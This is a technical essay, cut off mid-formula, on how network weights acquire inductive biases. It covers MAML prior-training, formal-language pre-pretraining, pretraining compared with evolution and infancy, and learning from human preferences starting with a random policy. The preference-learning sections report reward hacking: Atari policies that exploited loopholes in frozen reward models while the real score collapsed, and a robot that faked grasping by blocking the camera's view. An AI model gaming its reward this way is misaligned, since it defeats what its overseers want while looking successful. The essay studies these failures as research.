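The second reviewer's explanation of the faster learning fits this possibility. The conditioned networks may just represent every item very differently from every other, which leaves them the much easier task of attaching the right attributes to well-separated items. Larger random weights might also separate the items, without any selection. In the pole task, both the genetic algorithm and evolutionary conditioning add noise for 2,000 generations, so similar weight sizes could also explain part of the resemblance between their pushes, though probably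 not the agreement about left and right.

The second reviewer also questioned how much the results depend on the settings. Each lifetime lasted 100 passes, but even the most conditioned networks needed 148 to master the task, so a somewhat longer lifetime might have removed the odd combination of poor performance and fast learning. Three parents per generation also seemed very few to the reviewer, who questioned the work's novelty as well. Midler and Pan Vazquez say that earlier models passed learned weights from parent to child. The reviewer replied that Hinton and Nowlan had already avoided this in 1987, and that the algorithm closely resembles published methods for learning to learn, such as model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), in which gradient descent replaces selection in the outer loop.

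### A grammatical bias from invented languages

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used MAML to give a network a bias they had specified in advance. People learn the grammar of a language from far less text than networks need. Bayesian models can also do this on a small scale, by starting with a prior over possible grammars and updating it with each example, but they become too slow on large amounts of real text. McCoy and Griffiths wanted a network with a Bayesian model's prior that could still handle real text.

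The researchers took the prior from a model of formal languages by Yang and Piantadosi. A formal language is a set of strings that follow an exact rule. For example, (AB)+ contains every string made of one or more copies of AB, such as AB, ABAB and ABABAB. If A is a preposition and B a noun phrase, the same rule produces English phrases like "under the vase on the table in the library". The prior builds languages from a small set of such rules and gives higher probability to languages with short definitions. It is therefore a simplicity bias, like the one in random networks, except that the researchers chose what counts as simple.

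A program then draws languages from this prior, and the network practises learning them. For each language, a copy of the network trains on one set of strings and is tested on another. The outer loop then changes the starting weights θ of the original so that the next copy would do better on the test after training. With a single training step, the update is

θ ← θ − β · ∇ L_test(θ − α · ∇ L_train(θ))

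where L is the error on predicting the next symbol, ∇ stands for its slopes with respect to the weights, and α and β are step sizes. The expression in brackets is the copy after it has learned. So MAML, like evolutionary conditioning, judges a set of starting weights by what they lead to after learning, but it calculates how to improve them instead of trying random changes. McCoy and Griffiths call the result a prior-trained network. They used LSTMs, because transformers took on the bias less well.

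They tested the network on 56 formal languages it had not seen during this practice. It learned them from nearly as few examples as the Bayesian model, while a network of the same design with ordinary random weights needed about ten times as many. It was also much faster, taking at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian model took between one minute and seven days.

The networks were next trained on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children. The prior-trained network did only slightly better, with a perplexity of 19.67 against 19.75 for the standard one. This isn't surprising, because a bias matters less when a network has so much text to learn from. With less text, the advantage was sometimes larger. Small networks that trained on one thirty-second of the words reached a perplexity of 51.2 with the prior and 57.4 without it. But the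 largest networks gained little from the prior when they had very little English. McCoy and Griffiths suspect that a network needs a certain amount of English to adapt a bias that was formed on languages with at most ten words.

The bias showed more clearly in two kinds of pattern that the invented languages shared with English, recursion and repetition. An example of recursion is "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". McCoy and Griffiths checked whether the networks gave the ending "is blue" a higher probability in correct sentences than in faulty ones such as "the book was on the chair is blue". As the sentences got longer, the prior-trained network's performance usually declined less. For repetition, some of the invented languages contained strings that repeat themselves, and the prior-trained network was quicker to predict a repeat of an English sentence it had just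 seen. Elsewhere the gains were small or absent. On one set of grammar tests, the scores were 73.3 and 73.2 per cent when the questions about recursion were excluded.

McCoy and Griffiths distinguish prior-training from pretraining. Pretraining is a form of learning, since the network acquires information that gives it a head start on later tasks. Prior-training is a form of learning to learn. Pretraining changes a network's inductive bias too, but only as a by-product, whereas prior-training aims at the bias directly and lets the researcher decide what it should be. They also tried ordinary pretraining on the invented languages and found that it did not work well for their purpose. They do not claim that people got their linguistic biases through anything like MAML, which they use only as a tool. (Whether pretraining on ordinary text resembles evolution is a separate question.)

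### Brackets before English

Later work shows that plain training on an invented language can help after all, at least with transformers. In *Injecting structural hints* (2023), Papadimitriou and Jurafsky first trained a GPT-2-sized network on a formal language with a single structural principle, then on a limited amount of English, Japanese or Basque. They treated the first stage as a way to install a bias and measured how easily the network then learned each human language.

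Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, call this stage pre-pretraining. It has no outer loop at all. A network with random weights trains on the formal language for a while, and ordinary pretraining on web text continues from the weights that result. Hu and colleagues compared four formal languages, three of which consist of brackets that open and close:

| Language | Example | Nested structure | Effect on learning English |
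|---|---|---|---|
| One type of bracket | ((())) | Yes | Helped |
| Many types, properly nested | ([{}]) | Yes | Helped |
| Many types, allowed to cross | ([{])} | Yes | Helped most |
| Copying | 123123 | No | Hurt |

They expected a formal language to help if it had nested structure, like the clauses and phrases of human languages, and if a transformer could learn it reliably, including for strings longer than those it trained on. To judge learnability in advance, they used C-RASP, a restricted programming language. Some transformer can recognise any formal language that a C-RASP program can define. Crossing brackets meet both conditions and copying meets neither, which agrees with the results. Properly nested brackets of many types are a partial exception, because they came second even though C-RASP cannot define them. The results therefore support the nesting condition more strongly than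 the C-RASP condition.

In the main comparison, Hu and colleagues trained a transformer with 160 million weights on about 665 million tokens of web text. Pre-pretraining on crossing brackets worked best with around 30 million tokens, the smallest amount they tried. The same number of steps on extra web text helped less. Random strings made the network worse than no pre-pretraining, so not all early training is useful. Hu and colleagues also tested imitation data that matched the brackets' short-range statistics, such as which three symbols tend to follow each other, but didn't follow the rule that every bracket must close. This data was less effective than the real brackets.

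Training on crossing brackets reduced the data needed by a larger transformer, with a billion weights, by a third. The network reached the same error after 1.10 billion tokens in total, compared with 1.63 billion for an ordinary one. Each token of brackets replaced about 17 tokens of English. The network also did better on a test that pairs correct sentences with faulty ones, such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain", although the smaller model got worse on some types of sentence. Even 1.6 billion tokens is very little text for a model of this size, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would last through a full pretraining run.

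Hu and colleagues also tested whether the parts of the network that had formed on brackets were still used for English. After pre-pretraining, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the whole network on English and switched off all the other heads. The network predicted English much better with this half than with a random half or with the heads that had not mattered for brackets. It was evidently still using parts that had formed on brackets, even though English training could have changed them. The complete network did better still, so the remaining heads had become useful too. They seem to have been especially important for the forms of words, about which brackets contain no information.

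## Pretraining compared with evolution and infancy

Evolutionary searches and invented languages are deliberate ways to give a network a useful start. Ordinary pretraining also provides one, on a far larger scale, and researchers have compared it with both evolution and infancy. If pretraining corresponds to evolution, the base model is the newborn, and its lifetime consists of fine-tuning and whatever it learns from the text in its context. If pretraining corresponds to infancy, the untrained network is the newborn, and during pretraining it takes in the world like an infant who can't do much yet.

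What counts as an instinct in a language model depends on whether pretraining is compared to evolution or to infancy. If pretraining is like evolution, a base model's habits are inborn, and preference tuning starts with something like an animal that already has instincts. If it is like infancy, the model has learned those habits, and only the much weaker biases of untrained networks are inborn.

### Pretraining as evolution

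The comparison with evolution began partly as a defence of neural networks. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, pointed out that networks need far more practice than people. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, learned from perhaps 100 million games, while Lee Sedol, the champion it played, had probably played about 50,000. Some advocates of deep learning answered that comparing networks with people in this way is unfair, because people also benefit from other experience and from that of their ancestors. A network would need an immense pretraining phase to make up for evolution.

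Lake and colleagues agree that people have a much richer starting point. Infants expect objects to persist and to be solid, and they understand that other people have goals. Lake and colleagues doubt that gradient descent could produce all this from scratch. Evolution changes the structure of the brain as well as the strength of its connections. It is slow and hits many dead ends, but it can build complex structures given enough time. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a fixed architecture, so if the architecture is unsuitable, more data may not help. Any improvements to the architecture come from researchers.

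Later progress has weakened this doubt but not removed it. Machines used to need thousands of examples to learn a task that people can learn from a few, and Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, credit large pretrained models with bridging this gap. These models have fixed architectures and learn by gradient descent. But most are transformers, a design that researchers introduced in 2017, so they also fit Lake and colleagues' description of people directing the search for better structures.

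Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, describes evolution as a pretrained model, with natural selection as the teaching signal. Training a network from random weights may be more like simulating evolution than like an adult learning a new concept. Evolution also limits what an animal can learn, so scientists who train animals in the laboratory have to adapt the tasks to what the species naturally does.

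In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution." He gave the example of a zebra, which runs after its mother a few minutes after birth. It has had no time to learn this by trial and error, so evolution must have built the ability in. Engineers can't repeat evolution, but they can train a network to imitate documents from the internet, which also produces something with a lot of built-in knowledge and ability.

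Karpathy has practical reasons for wanting such a start. In OpenAI's early years, he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that starts with random key presses and clicks almost never earns a reward, so it has little to learn from. Today's versions start from a language model.

Patel objected that evolution gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge, because the genome is too small to contain the brain's connections, whereas pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy thought the objection was fair, but he replied that a model develops general procedures during pretraining as well as storing facts. One of these is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the input without any change to the model's weights. Karpathy would prefer to keep the procedures and remove some of the facts, because he thinks models rely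 too much on the facts.

Patel's distinction is too sharp, since evolution also passes on some specific behaviour, such as the burrowing of deer mice. But a base model can still store far more information than a genome. Patel calculates that the 70-billion-weight version of the language model Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of storage for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. The total is roughly 10¹² bits, more than 150 times the capacity of the human genome. A base model therefore has room for a great many specific facts that no animal could inherit.

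### Pretraining as infancy

Cusack and colleagues make the most detailed case for comparing pretraining with infancy. They start by asking why human babies are so slow to move on their own. Horses and chickens can walk on their first day, but babies typically cannot roll over until about seven months or walk until about a year. The traditional explanation is that walking upright limits the width of the pelvis, so a baby with a large head must be born early, while its brain is still immature. In another version, the limit is the energy that a mother can supply.

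If either explanation were right, human birth should come unusually early in the development of the brain. To check this, Cusack and colleagues used a model that compares the timing of 271 events in brain development, such as the formation of particular groups of neurons, across 18 species of mammal. The events happen in much the same order everywhere, so each has a position E on a common scale. For each species, the age t at which an event happens, in days after conception, follows

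ln t = a + bE

with a and b depending on the species. The ages this predicts correlate almost perfectly with the measured ones (r = 0.993).

Birth is an exception, because it comes at very different points on the scale in different species. Mice are born early in their brain development and sheep late, with humans in between. By the time a human is born, most brain structures have formed their neurons and extended the long fibres that connect them. Many of the contact points between neurons and much of the fatty insulation around the fibres have yet to form.

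Human development is also slower. The slope b is 3.72 for humans and 2.91 for sheep, so between two events where a sheep's age grows tenfold, a human's grows about 19-fold. Even starting from the same stage of brain development, a human has much more time to learn before the next.

How immature a human newborn seems depends on which species we compare it with. According to *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* (2023), human infants are underdeveloped at birth compared with other primates. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* (2025) reports that a human newborn's brain has 26 to 30 per cent of its adult mass, compared with 40 per cent for a chimpanzee's. Cusack and colleagues provide good evidence against the idea that the newborn brain is too immature to function, but they don't show that humans are born at the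 same stage of development as their closest relatives.

Brain scans of infants support the claim that the brain is already working. The main long-distance connections in a newborn's brain are much like an adult's, and activity fluctuates together across groups of regions that resemble adult networks, including some involved in planning and control. Between two and nine months, the brain responds differently to faces, places and bodies. At three months, learning a sequence of pictures changes activity in the hippocampus, which is important for memory.

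Cusack and colleagues infer that babies spend their helpless early months learning a foundation model, a large network that learns from unlabelled data and can then adapt to many tasks. The learning would be self-supervised, meaning that the learner looks for patterns in its input, for example by predicting what comes next. Infants can do little that a reward could reinforce, and they know so few words before eight months that people can't teach them much by naming things. But they receive a rich stream of sights, sounds and touch, which self-supervised learning can use.

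On this account, an infant learns in two stages. It first develops internal representations of the world that do not yet control its behaviour, and later connects them to words and actions, as engineers fine-tune a pretrained model. Cusack and colleagues find some support for this in simulated robots. A network that learns to walk by reward usually has to start again to learn to run, whereas one that first watches without acting can adapt to both more easily. They also mention, as a difficulty for their account, that macaques seem to develop visual representations quite similar to ours in a much shorter helpless period.

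The infancy reading still allows for newborns to have biases. Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Cusack (2020), in *The Next Big Thing(s) in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, listed some that researchers broadly agree on. Babies look longer at top-heavy patterns, which later develops into a preference for faces. They are also drawn to some aspect of the way living things move, and they prefer speech to other sounds, although hearing in the womb may partly explain that. A language model with random weights starts pretraining with no biases as specific and useful as these.

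### Do infants learn by acting?

The main objection to Cusack and colleagues is that babies are not passive. In *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents* (2025), Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu accepted that the newborn brain is fairly mature and that infants learn from statistical patterns, but rejected the idea of a first stage in which this learning is separate from goals and actions. Within weeks of birth, infants cry to attract a caregiver and learn from rewards. Between two and five months, they begin to make sounds specifically to get an adult to respond, and the responses help them learn the sounds of their language.

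In a classic experiment, babies of two or three months kick more when their kicks move a mobile above the cot. Xu and Triesch (2026), in *Infants and Mobiles*, simulated this behaviour with a model that actively tests what causes what. Alternative models failed under some conditions.

Zettersten and colleagues also argue that different skills develop together. By three months, babies' own experience of acting changes what they expect other people to do, and at three or four months language begins to affect how they categorise what they see. A focus on walking and talking also misses useful things that newborns do, such as turning towards a nipple, seeking eye contact and getting adults to look after them. The long dependency may exist so that infants can learn from other people, as *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* also argues.

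Another argument against the two-stage account comes from differences between children. Infants start walking at ages that vary by months, partly because of how caregivers handle them. If a long period without action improved later learning, late walkers should have an advantage. Zettersten and colleagues report that, if anything, early walkers also develop language earlier. This finding is not decisive, because some children may develop faster in every respect, and walking may itself lead to more conversation.

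Cusack and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply. They had already addressed part of the criticism in their original article, where they accepted that babies shape their own input through curiosity and learn from their caregivers. Accepting this preserves the general comparison with pretraining, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that early representations are not yet connected to action. That claim also makes the mobile experiment hard to explain.

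Later imaging has strengthened the claim about early representations. O'Doherty (2026), in *Modelling Infant Development*, describes brain scans of awake babies from a study co-authored by Cusack. The analysis covers 101 two-month-olds who looked at 36 pictures, three from each of 12 categories. The team found rich visual categories in the underside of the temporal lobe, which responds to kinds of object in adults. They also compared the babies' responses with the internal representations of three versions of AlexNet, the image classifier from the face experiments: one untrained, one trained with labels and one trained without. O'Doherty reports that networks of this kind are useful models of the infant brain as well as the adult one.

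A two-month-old cannot name these objects or pick them up, so the categories must form without either. But the scans do not show how much comes from two months of looking and how much was there at birth. They also do not directly address Zettersten and colleagues' objection, because a baby could have rich visual categories and also be learning from the results of its actions.

### Networks with an infant's or a chick's view

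Training a network on what a young animal sees tests the infancy reading more directly. Orhan and Lake did this with video from three children who wore head cameras for an hour or two a week between the ages of 6 and 31 months. Yuan explains in *Beyond learnability* that the networks learned without labels, by bringing similar images closer together in their internal representations. On tests such as image classification, they performed about 70 per cent as well as networks trained the same way on ImageNet's clear photographs. They were more sensitive than those networks to background and general layout, and worse at fine detail.

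Yuan takes this as evidence that children could learn sophisticated visual representations without inborn biases. That goes a little too far, because the training method has its own bias. It makes altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping or rotating it, and trains the network to treat them as the same thing, an assumption the researchers supplied. Yuan compares the copies with the many views a child gets of one object by moving around and handling it, but a child has to act to get those views.

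In *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning*, Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters where a child looks. They recorded toddlers' eye movements and trained networks on the centre of the toddlers' visual field. A few minutes of this video were enough for the networks to learn strong representations of objects, while simulated alternatives to the toddlers' gaze gave weaker ones. This suggests a compromise between the two sides, in which the learning itself may be self-supervised, as Cusack and colleagues propose, while the child's behaviour selects good material for it.

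Experimenters cannot control everything a child sees, but they can raise a chick with very little to look at. In Justin Wood's laboratory, newly hatched chicks lived in chambers where the only object was a virtual one on a screen. The experimenters then rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine and trained networks on the views of a simulated agent moving through them. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* reports that both the chicks and the networks came to recognise the object from unfamiliar angles. The networks that learned by treating images close together in time as related also tended to succeed and fail at the same angles as the chicks.

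The experiment is good evidence against the view that networks need vastly more visual experience than a newborn animal to learn this skill. It also makes it less likely that chicks need inborn knowledge of particular objects. But it does not show that a chick begins with as little inborn structure as a network, because similar performance can come from different mixtures of inborn structure and learning. The networks also had some inborn structure, including the assumptions built into convolution and the experimenters' rule that images close in time belong together.

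The networks also lacked the chicks' inborn tendency to form an attachment, which is the part of imprinting that most resembles an instinct. A chick that has imprinted on an object shows that it recognises the object by staying close to it. A network has no urge to approach anything, so the experimenters had to work out from its internal representations whether it could tell the objects apart. The match between chicks and networks therefore covers only what a chick learns to see.

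### What each process supplies

The table compares the three processes, with a language model as the example of pretraining.

| | Evolution | Infancy | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | The lives of countless ancestors | About 12 million words in the first year, plus everything the infant sees, hears and feels | 10 to 15 trillion tokens |
| Source of the signal | Survival and number of offspring | Patterns in the senses, results of actions, other people | The next token of a text |
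| Does the learner act? | Yes | Yes, within narrow limits | No |
| Drives | Evolution creates them | Present from birth | No separate drives |
| What is passed on | A genome that guides the growth of a brain | The child's own brain, to its later self | A complete set of weights |

The difference in the amount of language is enormous. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning Through a Child’s* *Egocentric Input* (2026) contrasts the millions of words that children learn from with the billions or trillions behind language models. One estimate is that a child hears at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while a large model trains on about 10 trillion, or 100,000 times as many. Cusack and colleagues' figure of a million words a month would give 144 million by the same age, which hardly changes the comparison. They estimate that infants need tens of thousands of times less data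 than machines, but for language that is now too low. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are more than a million times what a baby hears in its first year. (Tokens are often shorter than words, but this makes little difference at such a scale.)

The gap is smaller for vision. If a baby sees a new object every 10 seconds for 10 hours a day, as Cusack and colleagues assume, it sees about 1.3 million in a year. CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, was trained on 400 million pairs, roughly 300 times as many. Hernandez-Garcia warns that comparisons like this often underestimate the data animals receive, because animals see each object continuously from changing angles while also hearing and touching it. A baby's advantage in language may therefore come partly from other kinds of data and partly from evolution.

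There is no comparable count for evolution, but its signal is clearly much less informative. Natural selection responds to whether an animal survives and how many offspring it has, which provides very little information about any single thing the animal did. Pretraining provides a correct answer for every token, and gradient descent uses it to adjust all the weights. In this respect, pretraining is much more like the self-supervised learning that Cusack and colleagues attribute to infants than like evolution.

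Pretraining differs from both evolution and infancy in how the learner gets its data. Animals act during both, and what they do affects what happens to them. A language model's predictions during pretraining don't affect the text that comes next, because people have already written it. In *Why AI systems don’t learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose a design, inspired by evolution and development, that would combine learning from observation with learning from action and use internal signals to switch between the two.

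Pretraining is more like evolution than infancy in what it passes on. All the models that developers fine-tune from one base model begin with the same abilities and habits, as members of a species begin with much the same instincts. An infant's learning benefits only that infant, unless it later teaches others. But pretraining passes on far more than evolution can. A foal inherits the ability to run but none of its mother's memories, while developers copy every weight of the base model, including everything it has learned.

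Both comparisons are weakest on drives. Hunger, fear and an interest in faces direct an infant's learning from the beginning, and they evolved because they helped its ancestors survive. Pretraining is directed only by next-token error. A model learns to continue descriptions of hungry or frightened people convincingly, but the error is just as low when it accurately continues a cruel remark as when it accurately continues a kind one. An animal has preferences before it knows much about the world, whereas developers normally add a reward for the outputs they prefer after a language model has acquired its knowledge.

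## A simulated robot taught a backflip from a random start

Preference learning with deep networks began without pretraining. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari video game players by asking people which of two short clips they preferred. The first clips came from a policy network with random weights, which had seen no demonstrations and had no access to a score.

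The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a one-legged robot in a two-dimensional world. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (Gandhi, Oates and colleagues, 2019), which later used the same robot, describes its state with 11 numbers and its action at each step with three. After 900 comparisons, Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the comparisons took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The team also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, based mainly on how fast the robot rotates backwards, but the resulting flips looked less elegant than those learned from comparisons.

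### Acting, comparing and fitting

The method has three processes, which run at the same time:

1. Acting: the policy controls the robot, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its weights to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. Comparing: a person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also answer "tie" or "can't tell", and the program drops the pairs that nobody could judge.
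3. Fitting: gradient descent adjusts the reward model so that it predicts the choices people have made so far.

For the robots, the reward model was a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. It predicted the reward from the robot's state and action at one moment. Christiano and colleagues trained three such networks on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their outputs. They mostly showed people the pairs of clips on which the three networks disagreed most.

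People judge whole clips, but the policy needs a reward at every step. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the two. If R_A is the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip A, and R_B is the same for clip B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other.

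Suppose that each clip has 15 steps, and that the reward model gives an average of 0.2 per step in clip A and 0.1 in clip B. The totals are 3.0 and 1.5, so

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which changes the prediction to 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.79. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's actual choice. It is about 0.24 if the person picks A and about 1.54 if they pick B. If they pick B, gradient descent raises the rewards for what happened in B and lowers those for what happened in A. The allowance for random answers keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95, so a single careless answer cannot produce a loss above 3.0.

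### Results on robots and Atari games

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight standard robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Backflips with Hopper | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg with Half-Cheetah | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed almost level for much of the time |
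| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Mixed |

The eight robot tasks and the seven games have a known reward or score, which the team hid from the policy and used to measure progress. It also let them replace the person with a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where people did better than the program. They had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a helpful intermediate goal. The results with human feedback come from a single run per task, so small differences mean little.

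On most of the Atari games, human comparisons worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. In Enduro, a driving game, random play hardly ever overtakes another car, and the same algorithm learned poorly from the true score. People tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their comparisons did better. In Qbert, the policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to judge. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) write in *Learning through human feedback* that the method failed completely in both Qbert and Breakout. That seems too harsh for Breakout, where the original paper reports substantial improvement, at least when the program made the comparisons.

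### Why random movement was enough

Without a baseline, the method depends on a random policy doing something worth comparing. Hopper helps because it has only three numbers to set at each step, so a random policy tries many different combinations within a few minutes of simulated time. Gravity, momentum and contact with the ground also help a lot by turning random forces into visible leaning, bouncing and falling.

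Gandhi and colleagues provide some evidence about how much useful behaviour this produces. They had people rate 400 clips of Hopper acting at random, each 0.3 seconds long, on how closely the clip resembled the matching part of a backflip video. Most clips got the lowest rating of 1, and each higher rating, up to 5, was rarer than the one before. So fragments that look somewhat like part of a backflip occur by chance, though a clip this short can resemble part of a flip without leading to one.

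Comparing two bad clips can also reveal that one is slightly better, even if both might get a 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. For the standard tasks, people had instructions for finding such differences. For Hopper, they were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right or, if the distances were roughly equal, the one in which it was higher. For Ant, if neither robot stood upright, they were to compare how high the robots' centres were. A person judging backflips can presumably prefer half a turn to none in the same way, but a random string of tokens contains hardly any partial progress to reward.

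Finally, people compared clips throughout training. In the robot tasks, 175 of the 700 comparisons used clips from the untrained policy, and the rest used clips from the policy as it improved. People could prefer a movement that was a little closer to a backflip than before, so the robot never had to do a complete one by accident.

In the standard version of several robot tasks, the simulation ends when the robot falls over, which reveals part of the goal. Christiano and colleagues replaced this ending with a penalty that the policy had to learn about from the comparisons.

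### How an untrained policy moves

An untrained policy tries some movements more than others. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (Adamczyk, 2025) studies this in a toy model where a network with random weights takes the position of a point as input and outputs the point's next move. Standard networks give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the point makes nearly the same move at each step and travels in an almost straight line.

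Adamczyk proves a limit on how far the path can bend. If s₀ is the starting position, sₜ the position after t steps and c the network's first action, then

|(sₜ − s₀) − ct| ≤ ½ · δ · L_a · L_π · t²

Here δ is an upper limit on the length of a step, L_a measures how strongly a change of action affects the next position, and L_π measures how strongly a change of position affects the action. This version of the formula assumes that the environment does not itself amplify small differences in position. If δ and L_a are 1 and L_π is 0.01, for example, the point is at most 0.5 units from the straight line after 10 steps. After 100 steps it could be 50 units away, so the path can eventually turn.

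The bias toward simple functions in random networks therefore has a counterpart in movement. Networks of the standard design tend to keep going in one direction, but which direction depends on the seed, as does the token an untrained language model predicts most often.

Such a bias can make exploration worse. When Adamczyk put a wall with a narrow gap in the point's way, paths from a fixed network often missed the gap. Drawing new random weights at every step made the point wander, and it eventually got through, but slowly. The most effective strategy was to use one network for the first steps and then start redrawing the weights.

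It is unclear how much of this applies to Hopper, because the toy model has no joints, gravity or falling. Christiano and colleagues' policies also chose their actions partly at random, and the training rewarded them for keeping some randomness. If the result carries over, the first clips would contain sustained pushes instead of trembling, which would probably be easier to see. But the same network would also tend to repeat much the same movement from the same starting position.

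### What the missing baseline cost

Without a behavioural baseline, the first comparisons show only a small, unrepresentative part of what the policy will later do. Christiano and colleagues tested how much this matters by collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to long volleys that endlessly repeated the same sequence of events.

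The reward model had learned only part of the goal, probably because a random Pong player misses the ball constantly and rarely scores, so early clips contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad and very little that scoring is good. The paper does not give this reason itself. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that were not in the comparisons. Leike and colleagues explain that the reward model may overestimate the reward for these situations, which encourages the policy to seek them out. A program made the comparisons in this test, so human error cannot be the cause.

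Even a reward model trained on comparisons from a whole training run may not be good enough to train a different policy. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues froze the finished reward models from successful runs and used them to train new policies. In three of the nine games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new policies did much worse than those trained with continuing feedback. They exploited loopholes that increased the predicted reward while the real score collapsed. With continuing feedback, people can mark such behaviour as bad once it appears, and Ibarz and colleagues saw no lasting exploitation of this kind.

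Continued feedback helps only if people can see what is wrong. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team solved this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge.

The reward model also started with random weights, so its first predictions were arbitrary. A policy trained on them might stop producing the behaviour that people would need to see to correct those predictions. To reduce the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy" in the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 comparisons from the untrained policy and trained the reward model on them for 200 passes before they began training the policy.

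### Adding a baseline before the comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues trained the policy to imitate an expert's play in each game before anyone compared clips, so it didn't start from random behavior. This helped most in games where random play rarely makes progress. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, preferences alone produced no progress. In Qbert, a policy that began with demonstrations did better after 1,100 comparisons than one without them did after 6,800. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

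Starting from demonstrations can also hurt performance. In Enduro, the expert played rather poorly, and policies that started from the expert's demonstrations did worse than those that started at random. In most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference, so a random start was evidently good enough for some tasks, though hopeless for others.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, found a way to provide a baseline without an expert. They argue that clips of a random policy are hard to judge because its behaviour is incoherent and covers few situations. Their robots therefore begin with a period of exploration, in which the reward at each step is

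r = log ‖s − s_k‖

where s is the robot's current state and s_k is the k-th most similar state among those already recorded. The reward is high when the robot is doing something unlike anything it has done before. After 10,000 steps of this, people start comparing clips.

With this method, Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons instead of 900. Exploration can't be the only reason for the reduction, because Lee and colleagues also switched to a learning algorithm that reuses old experience and updates the rewards assigned to it whenever the reward model changes. In a fairer test, they added the exploration period to their own version of Christiano and colleagues' method. This improved results on two of the three locomotion tasks they tried, a two-legged and a four-legged walker.

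Gandhi and colleagues gave people a video of a backflip to compare the robot with, but the policy itself started untrained. Their robot did two backflips in eight seconds after training with 350 ratings. Christiano and colleagues' method produced one with 350 comparisons, so a single backflip may require fewer than 900.

The 2017 design remains in use. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still treats its reward model as the standard one and tests a new method on Hopper and three of the other original robots. According to *MAPL* (2026), however, more recent work often uses pretrained models instead of people to make the comparisons, although preference learning for robot locomotion remains relatively unexplored. In such a system, a pretrained model can judge what counts as good movement even when the policy that learns to move starts from random weights.

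## Language models rewarded with little or no pretraining

A robot with three numbers to set at each step can stumble into part of a backflip, but a language model has far more ways to go wrong. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 20 tokens is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

Suppose, generously, that 100 of the 50,000 tokens would continue a sentence acceptably at each step. A model that picks tokens at random then has a 1 in 500 chance of picking an acceptable one, and about a 1 in 10⁵⁴ chance of picking 20 in a row. An untrained network is slightly biased towards repeating itself and may favour a particular token, but neither bias makes it more likely to produce a sentence.

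Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, give much the same reason for starting reinforcement learning from a pretrained language model. They compare language models with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, without human examples. One side usually wins such a game, however badly both play, so the reward distinguishes good moves from bad ones early on. An untrained language model produces random strings of tokens, which a judge could rank only by something like their length.

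### When every string earns the same reward

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy generates the string y, and R(y) the reward for it. Training tries to raise the average reward J. The slope of J with respect to the weights is

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = E[ R(y) ∇ log π(y) ]

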